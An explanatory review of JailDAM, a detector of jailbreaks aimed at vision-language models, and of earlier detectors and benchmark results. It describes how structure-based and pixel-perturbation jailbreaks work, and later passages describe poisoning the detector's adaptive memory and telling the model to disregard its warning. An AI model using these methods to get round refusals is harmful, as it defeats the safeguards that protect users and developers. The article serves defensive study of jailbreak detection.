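# JailDAM: detecting jailbreaks of vision-language models with an adaptive memory

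## Jailbreaks of vision-language models and earlier ways to detect them

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. JailDAM is a detector that judges whether an image and its accompanying text are an attempt to make a VLM produce forbidden content. It compares each input with a memory of unsafe concepts before the input reaches the VLM it protects, called the target model. The detector comes from *JailDAM* (2025), by Yi Nian, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues at the University of Southern California, the University of Toronto, the University of Maryland and the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They posted the preprint in April, the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) accepted it in July, and they released the code in September.

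Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for building a bomb. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model answer anyway. Against a text-only model, an attacker can use only text, such as role-play, invented scenarios or strings of odd characters. Images give attackers more options, partly because pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can adjust thousands of them at once in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. Text comes in discrete pieces, so improving a string by computer requires swapping pieces and trying again. In *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give this difference as the reason vision-language models are easier to jailbreak than text-only models.

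Images also seem to weaken the refusal itself. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a VLM's internal state at each layer matched refusal words such as "sorry". Direct harmful requests produced a strong signal. Jailbreaks produced a weaker one that peaked in later layers, and later still if they included a generated picture. The later the peak, the more often the attack succeeded. The delay may not be why the attacks succeed, but the correlation fits the idea that a model is slower to detect a harmful request when it has to piece the request together from a picture.

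### Readable requests and altered pixels

In a structure-based jailbreak, the attacker moves the harmful request into the image. For example, the image might show the heading "Steps to do [forbidden thing]" above three empty numbered lines on a white background, sent with the text "Please fill in the list." The text is harmless, but the request is plainly readable in the image. *FigStep* (2023) introduced an attack of this form that later researchers use as a standard test. Other versions replace the words in the image with a related picture, and the text asks about "the object in the image". *MMJ-Bench* (2024) uses the term "generation-based" for structure-based attacks.

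A perturbation-based jailbreak starts from an innocent image, say a photograph of a cat, and changes its pixels by numerical optimisation. The attacker looks for the image I′ that solves

minimise Σ −log p(yᵢ | I′), subject to ‖I′ − I‖ ≤ ε

where I is the original photograph, the yᵢ are the harmful outputs the attacker wants, and ε caps the change. A typical cap is 16/255, which means that no pixel value may move by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255. The usual method, projected gradient descent, computes how each pixel affects the loss, takes a small step, pulls the image back inside the cap and repeats. That calculation requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and gradients. The result still looks like a cat. It also often fails: when Huang and colleagues built a dataset of such images, they had to throw out many that drew harmless answers.

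The harmful meaning of a structure-based jailbreak is visible in the image, so a detector that recognises the content of pictures can look for it. An altered cat photograph shows only a cat, though the text beside it may reveal the attack. Nian and colleagues designed JailDAM for structure-based jailbreaks.

### How the earlier detectors work

According to Nian and colleagues, the earliest VLM jailbreak detector was *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It assumes that an attack depends on a carefully built template or pixel pattern, so small changes to the input should break an attack but not a harmless question. JailGuard makes eight altered copies of the input, rotating or blurring images or reducing their number of colour levels. It sends every copy to the target model and turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes how similar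 each answer is to all the others, and flags the input if any two of these similarity profiles diverge by more than a threshold or if all eight answers are refusals. JailGuard can mistake a harmless request for an attack when the request invites varied answers. For example, a model asked to suggest names for a group chat gives different names every time.

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the model's internal gradients. Xie and colleagues designed it for text-only models, and Nian and colleagues adapted it to VLMs for their comparison. The detector pairs the user's prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes the gradient, which records how each of the model's weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. In certain parts of the network, these gradients are similar across harmful prompts but not across harmless ones. Xie and colleagues split the weight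 matrices of Llama-2 7B into about 2.5 million rows and columns and kept those where this difference was largest. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradients and the stored harmful ones. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

NEARSIDE and HiddenDetect detect attacks from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. NEARSIDE, by Huang and colleagues, targets perturbed images. It records the last layer's activations for pairs of attacked and clean inputs, takes the difference within each pair, and averages these differences into a single vector, the "attacking direction". It flags a new input as an attack if the input's activations extend far enough along that direction.

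HiddenDetect starts from a list of refusal words. Jiang and colleagues translate the activations at each layer into scores over the model's vocabulary and compute their cosine similarity with that list. They add up the similarities over the layers that best separate unsafe from safe prompts, which are layers 16 to 29 in one 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. A high total means the model is internally close to refusing, even if it answers.

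Other researchers fine-tuned whole models, training existing ones further on new examples. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) introduced a VLM trained on images with human safety labels. The model reads a written policy and an image and returns a rating, a category and a reason. It was designed for cleaning datasets and moderating image generators, so detecting jailbreaks is not its original purpose. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) introduced VLGuard, a dataset for training the target model itself to refuse. Developers can mix it into the original training or apply it afterwards. Nian and colleagues used the VLGuard-trained models as a detector by asking them to label each input "safe" or "unsafe".

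AdaShield and FSD add a warning to the prompt and leave detection to the target model. FSD, the defence that goes with the FigStep attack, prompts the model to check the image for harmful written instructions. AdaShield's static version, AdaShield-S, puts a similar fixed warning before every query. In the adaptive version, AdaShield-A, a second language model refines the warning by trial and error on a small set of malicious examples, producing a pool of warnings for different attacks. AdaShield-A then picks the warning that suits the input. It also comes close to detecting attacks itself because, according to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), it can omit the warning when the input resembles none of the known attacks.

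### Three complaints, and how well they hold

Nian and colleagues object that many existing detectors need the target model's internals, that some are slow, and that many need labelled harmful data.

The objection that detectors need access to the model's internals is right for GradSafe, NEARSIDE and HiddenDetect. This matters little to a company that runs its own model, but a lot to one that builds on somebody else's through an API and has only black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs and read answers. Nian and colleagues also list JailGuard in a comparison table as unsuitable for black-box use. This looks like a mistake, because JailGuard needs only the target model's answers, and Zhang and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5 through the API.

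JailDAM fairly criticizes methods like JailGuard as slow, since JailGuard needs eight answers per input. Zhang and colleagues put the delay at one to two seconds if all eight run as one batch, at a cost of about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. A system that cannot batch them takes several times longer. This criticism does not apply to the rest of the field. NEARSIDE needs a single pass through the model and took 0.14 seconds per input on LLaVA, and the smallest LlavaGuard model took 0.075 seconds per image.

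The objection about harmful data is harder to judge because "needing" it can mean several things. Nian and colleagues mark JailGuard as needing harmful training data, but they also list its training cost as zero. Both can be true only if "training data" includes more than the data used to update a network's weights.

| Detector | Trains a network? | Labelled data with harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
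| LlavaGuard | Yes | 5,466 samples, 2,224 of them unsafe |
| VLGuard | Yes | 2,000 training images |
| NEARSIDE | No | 500 pairs of attacked and clean inputs per model, for the direction and the threshold |
| HiddenDetect | No | Six unsafe and six safe prompts to choose the layers, plus harmful prompts to collect refusal words |
| GradSafe (basic version) | No | Two unsafe and two safe prompts, for the reference gradients |
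| JailGuard | No | 70% of a labelled attack dataset, to choose the alterations and the threshold |

Roughly 280 of the 400 attacks in the image part of JailGuard's dataset were used to choose its settings. A user could copy the published settings without collecting any harmful data, and on text most of the alterations kept an accuracy of around 80% over a wide range of thresholds. But Zhang and colleagues advise users to retune for their own system. JailGuard therefore seems to need harmful data to be set up well, but not to run.

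The complaint that earlier detectors require a large, labelled set of harmful examples applies fully only to LlavaGuard and VLGuard, and less to NEARSIDE and JailGuard. GradSafe and HiddenDetect need so few examples that scarcity is no real obstacle. A stronger complaint is that examples of known attacks may not resemble the next one, and Zhang and colleagues concede that JailGuard may fail on unseen attacks. Even a few examples can bias a test. One of HiddenDetect's six unsafe prompts shows a numbered list with empty items, the same form as the FigStep attacks on which Jiang and colleagues then tested it.

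### Learning from harmless inputs only

One-class detectors need no examples of attacks. They train only on harmless data and flag inputs that differ from it. However, they can mistake unusual harmless inputs for attacks and miss attacks that resemble everyday use.

A common tool for this is the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. Training it on harmless inputs makes it good at rebuilding those, but it tends to do worse on anything different. The squared difference between input and output, called the reconstruction error, can therefore measure how unusual an input is. JailDAM uses this error as a score for harm, although an unusual input isn't necessarily harmful.

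JailDAM derives the autoencoder's inputs from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI released in 2021. One encoder turns images into vectors, and the other turns text into vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained them on pictures with their captions, so a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" end up close together. JailDAM can therefore compare a picture directly with a written concept, without access to the target model.

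All these detectors produce a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold above which an input counts as an attack. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs it flags. The developer can set the threshold from harmless data alone, for instance at the score that only 5% of harmless inputs exceed, but needs examples of attacks to measure the TPR.

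Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. It equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless inputs score 0.6 and 0.3. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the example detector has a TPR of two thirds and an FPR of one half. At 0.65, the TPR is the same and the FPR drops to zero. The AUROC is 0.83 at both thresholds, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that the threshold is well chosen.

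The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks) against the TPR. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set. Random scores give an AUPRC of about 0.7 if seven in ten test inputs are attacks, and about 0.01 if one in a hundred is. Precision in use also depends on how common attacks are. Among 1,000 requests with ten attacks, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags nine attacks and about fifty harmless requests.

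## How JailDAM works

JailDAM gives each image-text pair a single score without querying the target model. The score measures how much the input's relationship to a stored list of unsafe concepts differs from that of the harmless inputs used in training.

### From a content policy to a memory bank

To get the unsafe concepts, Nian and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o for 40 to 50 concepts per category of forbidden content, each one to four words long. They asked for features that identify the problem, broader classes it belongs to and settings where it often appears. For illegal activity, GPT-4o's list included "black market", "poaching", "tax evasion" and "counterfeit currency". CLIP turns each concept into a vector, and these vectors form the memory bank. GPT-4o generates the concepts once, before training, and is not used to judge inputs.

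Nian and colleagues used 40 concepts per category, having found no benefit from more. They also listed thirteen categories for the competing detectors, ranging from hate speech and malware to legal, financial and health advice. If the memory bank covers the same thirteen, it holds 520 vectors. The categories closely follow those of MM-SafetyBench, one of the attack collections in their tests, so the memory may work better on that collection than on attacks involving other topics.

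The prompt gives GPT-4o the name of a category but no policy text, so most of the detail in the concepts comes from what GPT-4o already associates with a word like "fraud". A company with unusual rules would have to add them to the prompt or edit the list of concepts by hand. For the privacy category, the eight concepts that Nian and colleagues present as GPT-4o's output are the same eight they gave as an example in the prompt.

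Some of the concepts aren't harmful in themselves. The hate speech list includes "racial slurs" and "neo-Nazi symbols", but also "online forums", "social media posts" and "hate crime legislation". Asking for common settings naturally produces such entries, but they make closeness to an entry in the memory weak evidence of harm. For example, a screenshot of a gardening forum is close to "online forums". JailDAM therefore needs a way to tell ordinary resemblances from suspicious ones.

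### Comparing an input with every concept

CLIP encodes the input's text and image separately, and JailDAM compares each with the memory bank:

Z = softmax(E(S) · Pᵀ / √d)

Here S is the text or the image, E(S) is its CLIP vector, P is the memory bank with one concept per row, and d is the number of values in each vector. The product E(S) · Pᵀ gives one similarity per concept. Softmax then replaces each similarity xᵢ with exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), so the results are all positive and add up to one. Nian and colleagues call these results attention features. JailDAM joins the text features to the image features, so 520 concepts give 1,040 numbers per input.

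Keeping the text and image separate makes sense for structure-based jailbreaks, where the text is often innocuous and the request is in the image. A network given both could learn how they usually go together.

Softmax, however, keeps the differences between similarities but discards their overall level. An input with a similarity of 0.1 to each of three concepts gets the features (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and so does an input with a similarity of 0.8 to each. The features therefore show which unsafe concepts an input resembles more than others, but not how much it resembles unsafe concepts in general.

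The differences may also be tiny. Suppose all vectors have length one and d is 768, as in one common version of CLIP. Similarities then lie between −1 and 1, and dividing by √768, about 27.7, narrows the range to between −0.036 and 0.036. With 520 concepts, every feature must then lie between 0.00179 and 0.00207, close to 1/520, or 0.0019. If an input has a similarity of 0.3 to one concept and 0.2 to all the others, the first concept's feature is 0.001930 and the rest are 0.001923.

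The detector can still work despite this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and small differences can still put inputs in the right order. But training becomes delicate, because a network that ignored its input and always produced 1/520 would be off by less than 0.00015 on every feature, leaving little error to learn from. If JailDAM keeps CLIP's vectors at their original length, which is well above one, the features spread out more. Nian and colleagues don't specify which version of CLIP they use or whether they rescale its vectors.

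The paper also doesn't explain how JailDAM handles long prompts. OpenAI's original CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens of text, or roughly 50 to 60 English words. Many text jailbreaks are much longer, so JailDAM would have to cut them, split them or use a different encoder.

### Scoring an input

The autoencoder, D, learns to rebuild the attention features of harmless inputs. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of

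MSE(D(Z), Z)

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the reconstruction error averaged over all the features. In use, JailDAM flags an input if this error, its harm score, exceeds a threshold τ.

As a made-up example, suppose there are three concepts and one set of features, and harmless inputs usually have features near (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). A new harmless input has features (0.34, 0.34, 0.32). The autoencoder rebuilds them as (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), for an error of about 0.00007. An attack has features (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The autoencoder was not trained to reproduce features this uneven, so it returns (0.38, 0.32, 0.30), for an error of about 0.024. Any threshold between the two errors separates the two inputs.

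A feature that is too low adds as much to the error as one that is too high, so an input can score as harmful because it resembles "tax evasion" less than usual. The choice of harmless training data therefore matters a great deal, because it defines what is usual. Nian and colleagues don't identify that data in their description of the method, and they don't give the size of the autoencoder or the value of τ.

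### Why it could work without examples of attacks

JailDAM can recognise attacks without having trained on any because it uses knowledge about harm from two other models. GPT-4o supplies a list of what the forbidden topics involve, and CLIP links those descriptions to images. For example, a picture of a pistol is close to "illegal weapons" in CLIP's embedding space, even if nobody has labelled it as an attack. JailDAM has no examples of how attackers present their requests, the information most likely to go out of date.

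Harmless inputs often resemble some unsafe concepts in regular ways. Photographs of kitchens contain knives, for example, and screenshots contain social media posts. If the training data includes enough of these inputs, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the patterns they produce, and they stop looking suspicious. A rule that flagged anything close to an unsafe concept would flag them too.

JailDAM can work only if attacks produce patterns that harmless inputs don't, and the autoencoder reconstructs those patterns poorly. An attacker who hides a request behind an everyday scene may produce everyday features. A large autoencoder may learn to copy almost any input, including attacks, while a very small one may fail on harmless inputs too. One-class detectors also tend to flag unfamiliar harmless inputs, and this weakness matters in later tests by other groups.

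### Rewriting the memory

As described so far, JailDAM is a fixed one-class detector. Its "adaptive memory" comes from test-time adaptation, which means changing a system while it is in use, without retraining. When an input meets a certain condition, JailDAM replaces the least-used entry in the memory bank with a new vector and leaves the autoencoder unchanged.

The new vector is what remains of the input after JailDAM subtracts a blend of the concepts it most resembles:

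R = S − Σ wᵢPᵢ

S is now the CLIP vector of the text or the image, and the sum runs over the K closest entries. The weights wᵢ are a softmax over the similarities between S and those entries, so they add up to one. Nian and colleagues intend the residual R to isolate what is new in the input.

If the memory holds two concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the input is (0.6, 0.8), the similarities are 0.6 and 0.8. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.45 and 0.55, so the blend of the two concepts is about (0.45, 0.55). Subtracting the blend from the input leaves a residual of about (0.15, 0.25).

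Because the residual has a length of only about 0.29, the same input, if it comes back, has a similarity of only 0.29 to the new entry JailDAM stored for it. Its similarities to the two old concepts are higher, at 0.6 and 0.8. Rescaling the residual to length one would raise the similarity to the new entry to 0.99, but Nian and colleagues don't mention rescaling.

The residual probably also contains more than what is new. In the example, the input is exactly 0.6 times the first concept plus 0.8 times the second, so the memory already accounts for all of it, and the best possible weights would leave a residual of zero. Softmax weights leave a residual even when the input is identical to the first concept, in which case it is about (0.27, −0.27).

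Although the autoencoder doesn't change, a new entry probably helps to detect the next attack by making one of the features behave differently from how it did in the autoencoder's training data. If the example had a third concept, (−1, 0), and it was the least used, the residual would replace it. The table shows the third feature, without the division by √d, for the original input, treated here as an attack, and for a harmless input of (0.8, −0.6).

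| Third entry in the memory | Third feature, attack | Third feature, harmless input |
|---|---|---|
| Old concept (−1, 0) | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Residual, not rescaled | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Residual, rescaled to length one | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The autoencoder was trained on inputs whose third feature was about 0.14, so a jump to 0.40 should raise the reconstruction error and expose a repeat of the attack. Without rescaling, the feature rises by about the same amount for the attack and the harmless input, so the update does little to separate them. Even with rescaling, the harmless input moves away from the training data.

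### What triggers an update

JailDAM gives two contradictory rules for when to update the memory. In the formula, the memory updates when the largest attention feature is above a threshold γ, and Nian and colleagues explain that a high value suggests a harmful input. In the caption of the overview diagram, it updates when similarity to the memory bank is low. Both rules appear in the spring 2025 preprint and the July revision. The front page of the code repository repeats the caption's rule.

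The formula's rule favors learning from attacks, because an input that strongly matches "drug trafficking" is more likely to be harmful than one that matches nothing. But the memory already covers such an input. The caption's rule fits the stated aim of learning about unseen attacks. It also fits the origin of the measure, which Nian and colleagues took from Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, who in 2016 used a low maximum as a sign that an input was unfamiliar to a classifier. However, most inputs unlike any unsafe concept are harmless.

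Under either rule, the threshold could be very hard to set. With 520 unit-length vectors and d = 768, the largest feature always lies between 0.00192 and 0.00207. The formula would therefore update the memory on every input at a threshold of 0.0019, and never at 0.0021. Nian and colleagues give no value for this threshold, γ. In their text they call it τ, which is also their symbol for the harm score's threshold, though the two apply to different quantities.

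In the paper's description, the usage counter tracks how often JailDAM accesses an entry to compute similarities. But JailDAM compares every input with every entry, so on a literal reading all the counts would be equal. Presumably the counter records something narrower, such as how often an entry is among the closest matches. If so, the update would first discard the concepts that harmless inputs hardly ever resemble, because JailDAM builds up the counts on harmless inputs during training. Yet a strong match with one of these concepts is probably among the clearest signs of an attack.

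When JailDAM replaces an entry, it also resets that entry's counter. If it resets the counter to zero, the new entry may immediately become the least used, and the next update would overwrite it. The memory would then hold 519 old concepts and one slot that keeps changing. A different reset value would avoid this, but Nian and colleagues don't give one.

It is also unclear whether JailDAM scores an input before or after updating its memory. In the formula for the harm score, JailDAM scores the input with the current memory and updates the memory afterwards, but the description of detection starts from a memory that has already been updated. In the second version, an input can affect its own score, which might help with the first example of a new attack but could also raise the score of an unusual harmless input. Because the paper leaves this and other choices open, including the value of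 K, two careful programmers could build quite different detectors from it.

### From detection to defence

JailDAM only labels inputs. To act on the labels, Nian and colleagues built JailDAM-D, which passes unflagged inputs to the target model unchanged. If JailDAM flags an input, JailDAM-D adds a warning before the user's original text that the input contains harmful content, along with an instruction not to answer and to reply "I am sorry".

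FSD and AdaShield-S warn the model on every query, whereas JailDAM-D adds no warning to requests that pass its detector, so an overcautious prompt can't affect the harmless ones among them. But JailDAM-D tells the model to refuse every request it flags, including harmless ones flagged by mistake.

The target model still receives the attack and may answer it despite the warning. An attacker could include a line telling the model to disregard any earlier warning. Blocking flagged inputs and returning a fixed apology would be simpler and would not depend on the model following a warning. Nian and colleagues don't discuss that option.

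### The risks of learning from unlabelled inputs

When JailDAM adds an input to its memory of unsafe concepts, nobody first checks whether the input is an attack. Nian and colleagues present this as a strength because the detector can adapt with little human supervision. The risks below are inferred from the design, and the paper's experiments don't test for them.

Harmless inputs could trigger updates to the memory. Under the formula's rule, a news photograph of police with seized cocaine might trigger one because it strongly matches "drug trafficking". Under the caption's rule, a picture of an unusual sea creature might trigger one because it matches nothing in the memory. In a real service, where attacks are rare, most updates could come from inputs like these. The problem would be hard to see in a test set made up mostly of attacks, because attacks would cause most of the updates.

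An attacker could do the same on purpose. Sending many inputs that trigger updates might push useful concepts out of the memory before the real attack. The attacker might instead try to fill the memory with vectors that raise the scores of ordinary requests, so that the service starts refusing legitimate users. The attacker can't see the memory, but can partly infer which inputs JailDAM flags from JailDAM-D's apologies. If replacements always land in the same slot, that greatly limits both the damage an attacker could do and what the detector could learn.

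Scores would also depend on earlier inputs, so a request that passed once could be refused later because of what other people sent in between. If a service ran ten copies of JailDAM, each would receive different inputs, and their memories would diverge. Investigating a missed attack would require a record of the memory at the time, and repeating a benchmark would require the same inputs in the same order.

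The threshold τ can also become miscalibrated. An operator might set it so that 5% of harmless inputs exceed it. Every update changes the features of all later inputs, including harmless ones, as the table above illustrates, but the autoencoder and τ stay fixed. After a few hundred updates, the false positive rate could be well above or below 5%.

An operator could reduce these risks by keeping the original concepts permanently and storing new entries separately, or by having a person approve each new entry. Freezing the memory would remove the risks, but it would also remove the benefit of adaptation, which raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11 in the paper's own tests, depending on the benchmark.

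## What the authors' own experiments found

Nian and colleagues compared JailDAM with five earlier detectors on attacks from three public benchmarks. JailDAM had the highest overall AUROC, at 0.955, against 0.851 for the runner-up. The paper has several reporting errors and gaps, but most are too small to erase that lead. A bigger problem is that all the harmless inputs came from one source, so the tests can't show whether JailDAM detects harm or just recognises that source.

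### The attacks and the harmless questions

The test used 528 attacks, a small sample of what the three benchmarks contain.

| Benchmark | Full collection | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 5,040 image-text pairs in 13 scenarios, with images related to a harmful query | 328 |
| FigStep | 500 forbidden questions on 10 topics, written into images | 50 |
| JailBreakV-28K | 20,000 text-based and 8,000 image-based attacks, built from 2,000 harmful queries | 150 |

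The last column is derived from the defence test results. For example, an undefended LLaVA model refused 28.35% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks, or 93 of 328.

Nian and colleagues describe all three benchmarks as structure-based, but five in seven JailBreakV-28K attacks use jailbreak text originally written for text-only models. A random sample of 150 would include about 107 such attacks, but the paper doesn't give the actual mix. These prompts are often very long, so a detector might pick them out by their style without identifying the harmful request.

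The harmless inputs came from MM-Vet, a benchmark of general ability. Its 218 questions about pictures test six skills, such as recognising objects, reading text and doing arithmetic. Nian and colleagues report 218 harmless test inputs, which would be all of MM-Vet and leave none for training the autoencoder.

JailDAM's detection results imply that the harmless set had 104 inputs, not 218. The VLGuard models could answer only "safe" or "unsafe", so their AUROC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. The larger VLGuard model scored 0.5048 on every benchmark, with AUPRCs of 0.7610, 0.3268 and 0.5929. These figures fit exactly if it flagged every attack and 103 of 104 harmless inputs. The AUPRCs are then the shares of attacks among flagged inputs (328/431, 50/153 and 150/253). A harmless set of 218 can't produce this combination of scores.

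MM-Vet-v2, an enlarged edition of MM-Vet, has 517 questions, and 104 is also a fifth of that, rounded up. A later paper describes an 80/20 split of MM-Vet-v2 for JailDAM. Most likely, the autoencoder trained on 413 of these questions and the detection test used the other 104. If so, JailDAM wasn't tested on its own training examples, which is reassuring. But 413 is a small training set for a network that may take 1,040 numbers per input.

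### Detection results

The table gives the AUROC for JailDAM and for the better-scoring version of each rival method. "7B" and "13B" mean that the rival method ran on a model with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters.

| Detector | Overall | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| GradSafe-7B | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.908 |
| HiddenDetect-13B | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
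| LlavaGuard-7B | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| VLGuard-7B | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.607 |
| JailGuard-13B | 0.477 | 0.471 | 0.518 | 0.803 |

JailDAM scores about 0.10 higher than the next-best method on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, and 0.04 higher on JailBreakV-28K. Its FigStep score is based on only 50 attacks, so it is uncertain by about 0.04 in either direction.

On AUPRC, JailDAM's biggest lead is on FigStep, where it scored 0.962 against 0.723 for LlavaGuard-7B. On MM-SafetyBench it scored 0.916, below the two HiddenDetect versions at 0.935 and 0.933. That loss may not be real, because with 328 attacks and 104 harmless inputs, JailDAM's AUROC of 0.947 implies an AUPRC of at least 0.93. Either one of JailDAM's two figures is wrong or it was tested on a different mix of inputs from the other methods.

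The overall scores can also be checked against the benchmark scores. If a detector gives the same harmless inputs the same scores throughout, its overall AUROC is the average of its three benchmark AUROCs, weighted by the number of attacks. This holds to within rounding for GradSafe, HiddenDetect and VLGuard. JailDAM's average is 0.948, slightly below the reported 0.955, which could be because its memory changes during the test. JailGuard's average is 0.569, well above the reported 0.477. LlavaGuard's figures don't match either.

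Some of the detectors that JailDAM was compared with did so badly that beating them means little. LlavaGuard-13B scored 0.380 overall, which is worse than chance. VLGuard-13B labeled almost everything unsafe, perhaps because its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests rather than label them. JailGuard also did worse than chance overall, and Nian and colleagues don't mention retuning it for their tests, as its developers recommend. GradSafe and HiddenDetect were stronger, though GradSafe's overall score fell from 0.851 to 0.672 when it ran on the larger model. The paper includes NEARSIDE in its overview of detectors but not in the tests.

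### What adaptation adds

Nian and colleagues ran JailDAM with and without memory updates. On average, this adaptation raised the AUROC by 0.057 and the AUPRC by 0.079. However, some of the "with adaptation" scores differ from the main results, although both should describe the same detector.

| AUROC | Frozen memory | With adaptation | Main results | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.904 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.851 |
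| FigStep | 0.838 | 0.945 | 0.961 | 0.862 |
| JailBreakV-28K | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.947 | 0.908 |

The gap between JailDAM's two scores on JailBreakV-28K matters most because it changes the ranking. JailDAM beats every rival at 0.947 but loses to GradSafe-7B at 0.873. The AUPRC differs by a similar amount (0.946 against 0.875), and the lower figure would put JailDAM behind GradSafe-7B and both versions of HiddenDetect. The April 2025 preprint and the revised paper both contain these conflicting numbers and don't explain them. The inputs may have come in a different order, which affects what JailDAM stores. But the MM-SafetyBench scores agree to four decimal places, so the order would have had to change only on the other two benchmarks.

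Even with the lower figures, JailDAM is ahead overall. Their average, weighted by the number of attacks, is about 0.926, compared with about 0.883 for the frozen version and 0.851 for GradSafe-7B. The frozen version's results may be more useful, because it avoids the risks of learning from unlabelled inputs. It leads clearly on MM-SafetyBench, comes second on FigStep and third on JailBreakV-28K.

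Adaptation helped most on FigStep, where it raised the score by 0.107. FigStep's attacks all share the same layout, so a memory entry made from one should help detect the next. The test was also unusually favourable to adaptation, because about 84% of the inputs were attacks and just 104 were harmless. Nian and colleagues didn't test adaptation on mostly harmless requests.

They also tested eight values for the number of concepts per category, from 5 to 100. The AUROC rose sharply from 5 to 15 concepts, stayed about level up to 40 and then fell slightly. They chose 40, apparently based on the same attacks they tested on, which would mean that JailDAM needed harmful examples for tuning, if not for training. This probably didn't inflate the results much, because the AUROC varied so little between 15 and 40.

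### A memory built for the tested topics

The thirteen policy categories that Nian and colleagues list match MM-SafetyBench's scenarios one to one, including unusual ones such as "government decision" and "health consultation". The paper also refers at one point to "Privacy Violence", MM-SafetyBench's odd name for its privacy scenario.

FigStep's ten topics are all on the list too, some under slightly different names. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a later benchmark that compares these collections, reports sixteen categories for JailBreakV-28K, so that collection can't match the list as neatly.

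JailDAM had therefore not trained on the attacks, but its memory probably held concepts for nearly every topic they covered. That is a fair test for a company whose policy names the right topics in advance, but it doesn't show much about how well JailDAM would catch attacks on a topic the policy leaves out. Nian and colleagues could have tested this by deleting, say, all the fraud concepts from the memory and measuring how many fraud attacks JailDAM still caught.

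The overlap doesn't explain all the results. The frozen memory scored 0.904 on MM-SafetyBench but only 0.838 on FigStep, although the list covers the topics of both. The form of the attack probably matters too. CLIP may link a picture of a pistol to "illegal weapons" more easily than it does a white page with a typed heading.

### Defence results

Nian and colleagues tested JailDAM-D, a defence that adds a warning to flagged inputs, on four models: LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, CogVLM and GPT-4o-mini. They compared it with FSD and the two versions of AdaShield. LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM date from 2023 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, so all are old by late 2026. A newer model might refuse more attacks without a defence, or respond differently to the warning.

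The experiments used the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall (the TPR), which here means the share of attacks that the target model refused. JailDAM-D had the best F1 in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, it scored between 0.975 and 0.980 on the three benchmarks, while the next-best method scored between 0.851 and 0.934.

AdaShield-A scored highest in the other two comparisons, both with CogVLM. On FigStep it had a perfect score, compared with 0.987 for JailDAM-D, and on JailBreakV-28K it scored 0.979, compared with 0.848. JailDAM-D's recall on JailBreakV-28K was only 0.75.

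This low recall is more likely due to CogVLM itself than to JailDAM's difficulty detecting complex attacks, which is how Nian and colleagues explain it. JailDAM doesn't use information from the target model, so with the same memory and threshold it should flag the same attacks whichever model it protects. With JailDAM-D in place, GPT-4o-mini refused all the JailBreakV-28K attacks, and the two LLaVA models refused about 98%. CogVLM probably received the warning on most of these attacks and answered some of them anyway.

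The published precision figures also reveal how many harmless requests each defence refused. They don't come from raw counts. On FigStep, AdaShield-S made LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse all 50 attacks and, as the figures for all three benchmarks imply, 31 of 218 harmless requests. Raw precision would be 50/81, or 0.62, but the paper gives 0.876. That is TPR/(TPR + FPR), the precision for equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs. Working backwards from this formula gives the share of harmless requests refused:

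| Target model | FSD | AdaShield-S | AdaShield-A | JailDAM-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.9% | 14.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.9% | 5.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| CogVLM | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.9% | 28.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

JailDAM-D's low rates of refusing harmless requests support the idea of warning the model only about suspicious inputs. AdaShield-S, which warns the model every time, made GPT-4o-mini refuse more than a quarter of harmless requests. But AdaShield-A did even better than JailDAM-D on three of the four models. The rates also aren't fully comparable, because they seem to come from different numbers of requests. JailDAM-D's rates match one or two refusals out of 104, while the other methods' rates match whole numbers of refusals out of 218.

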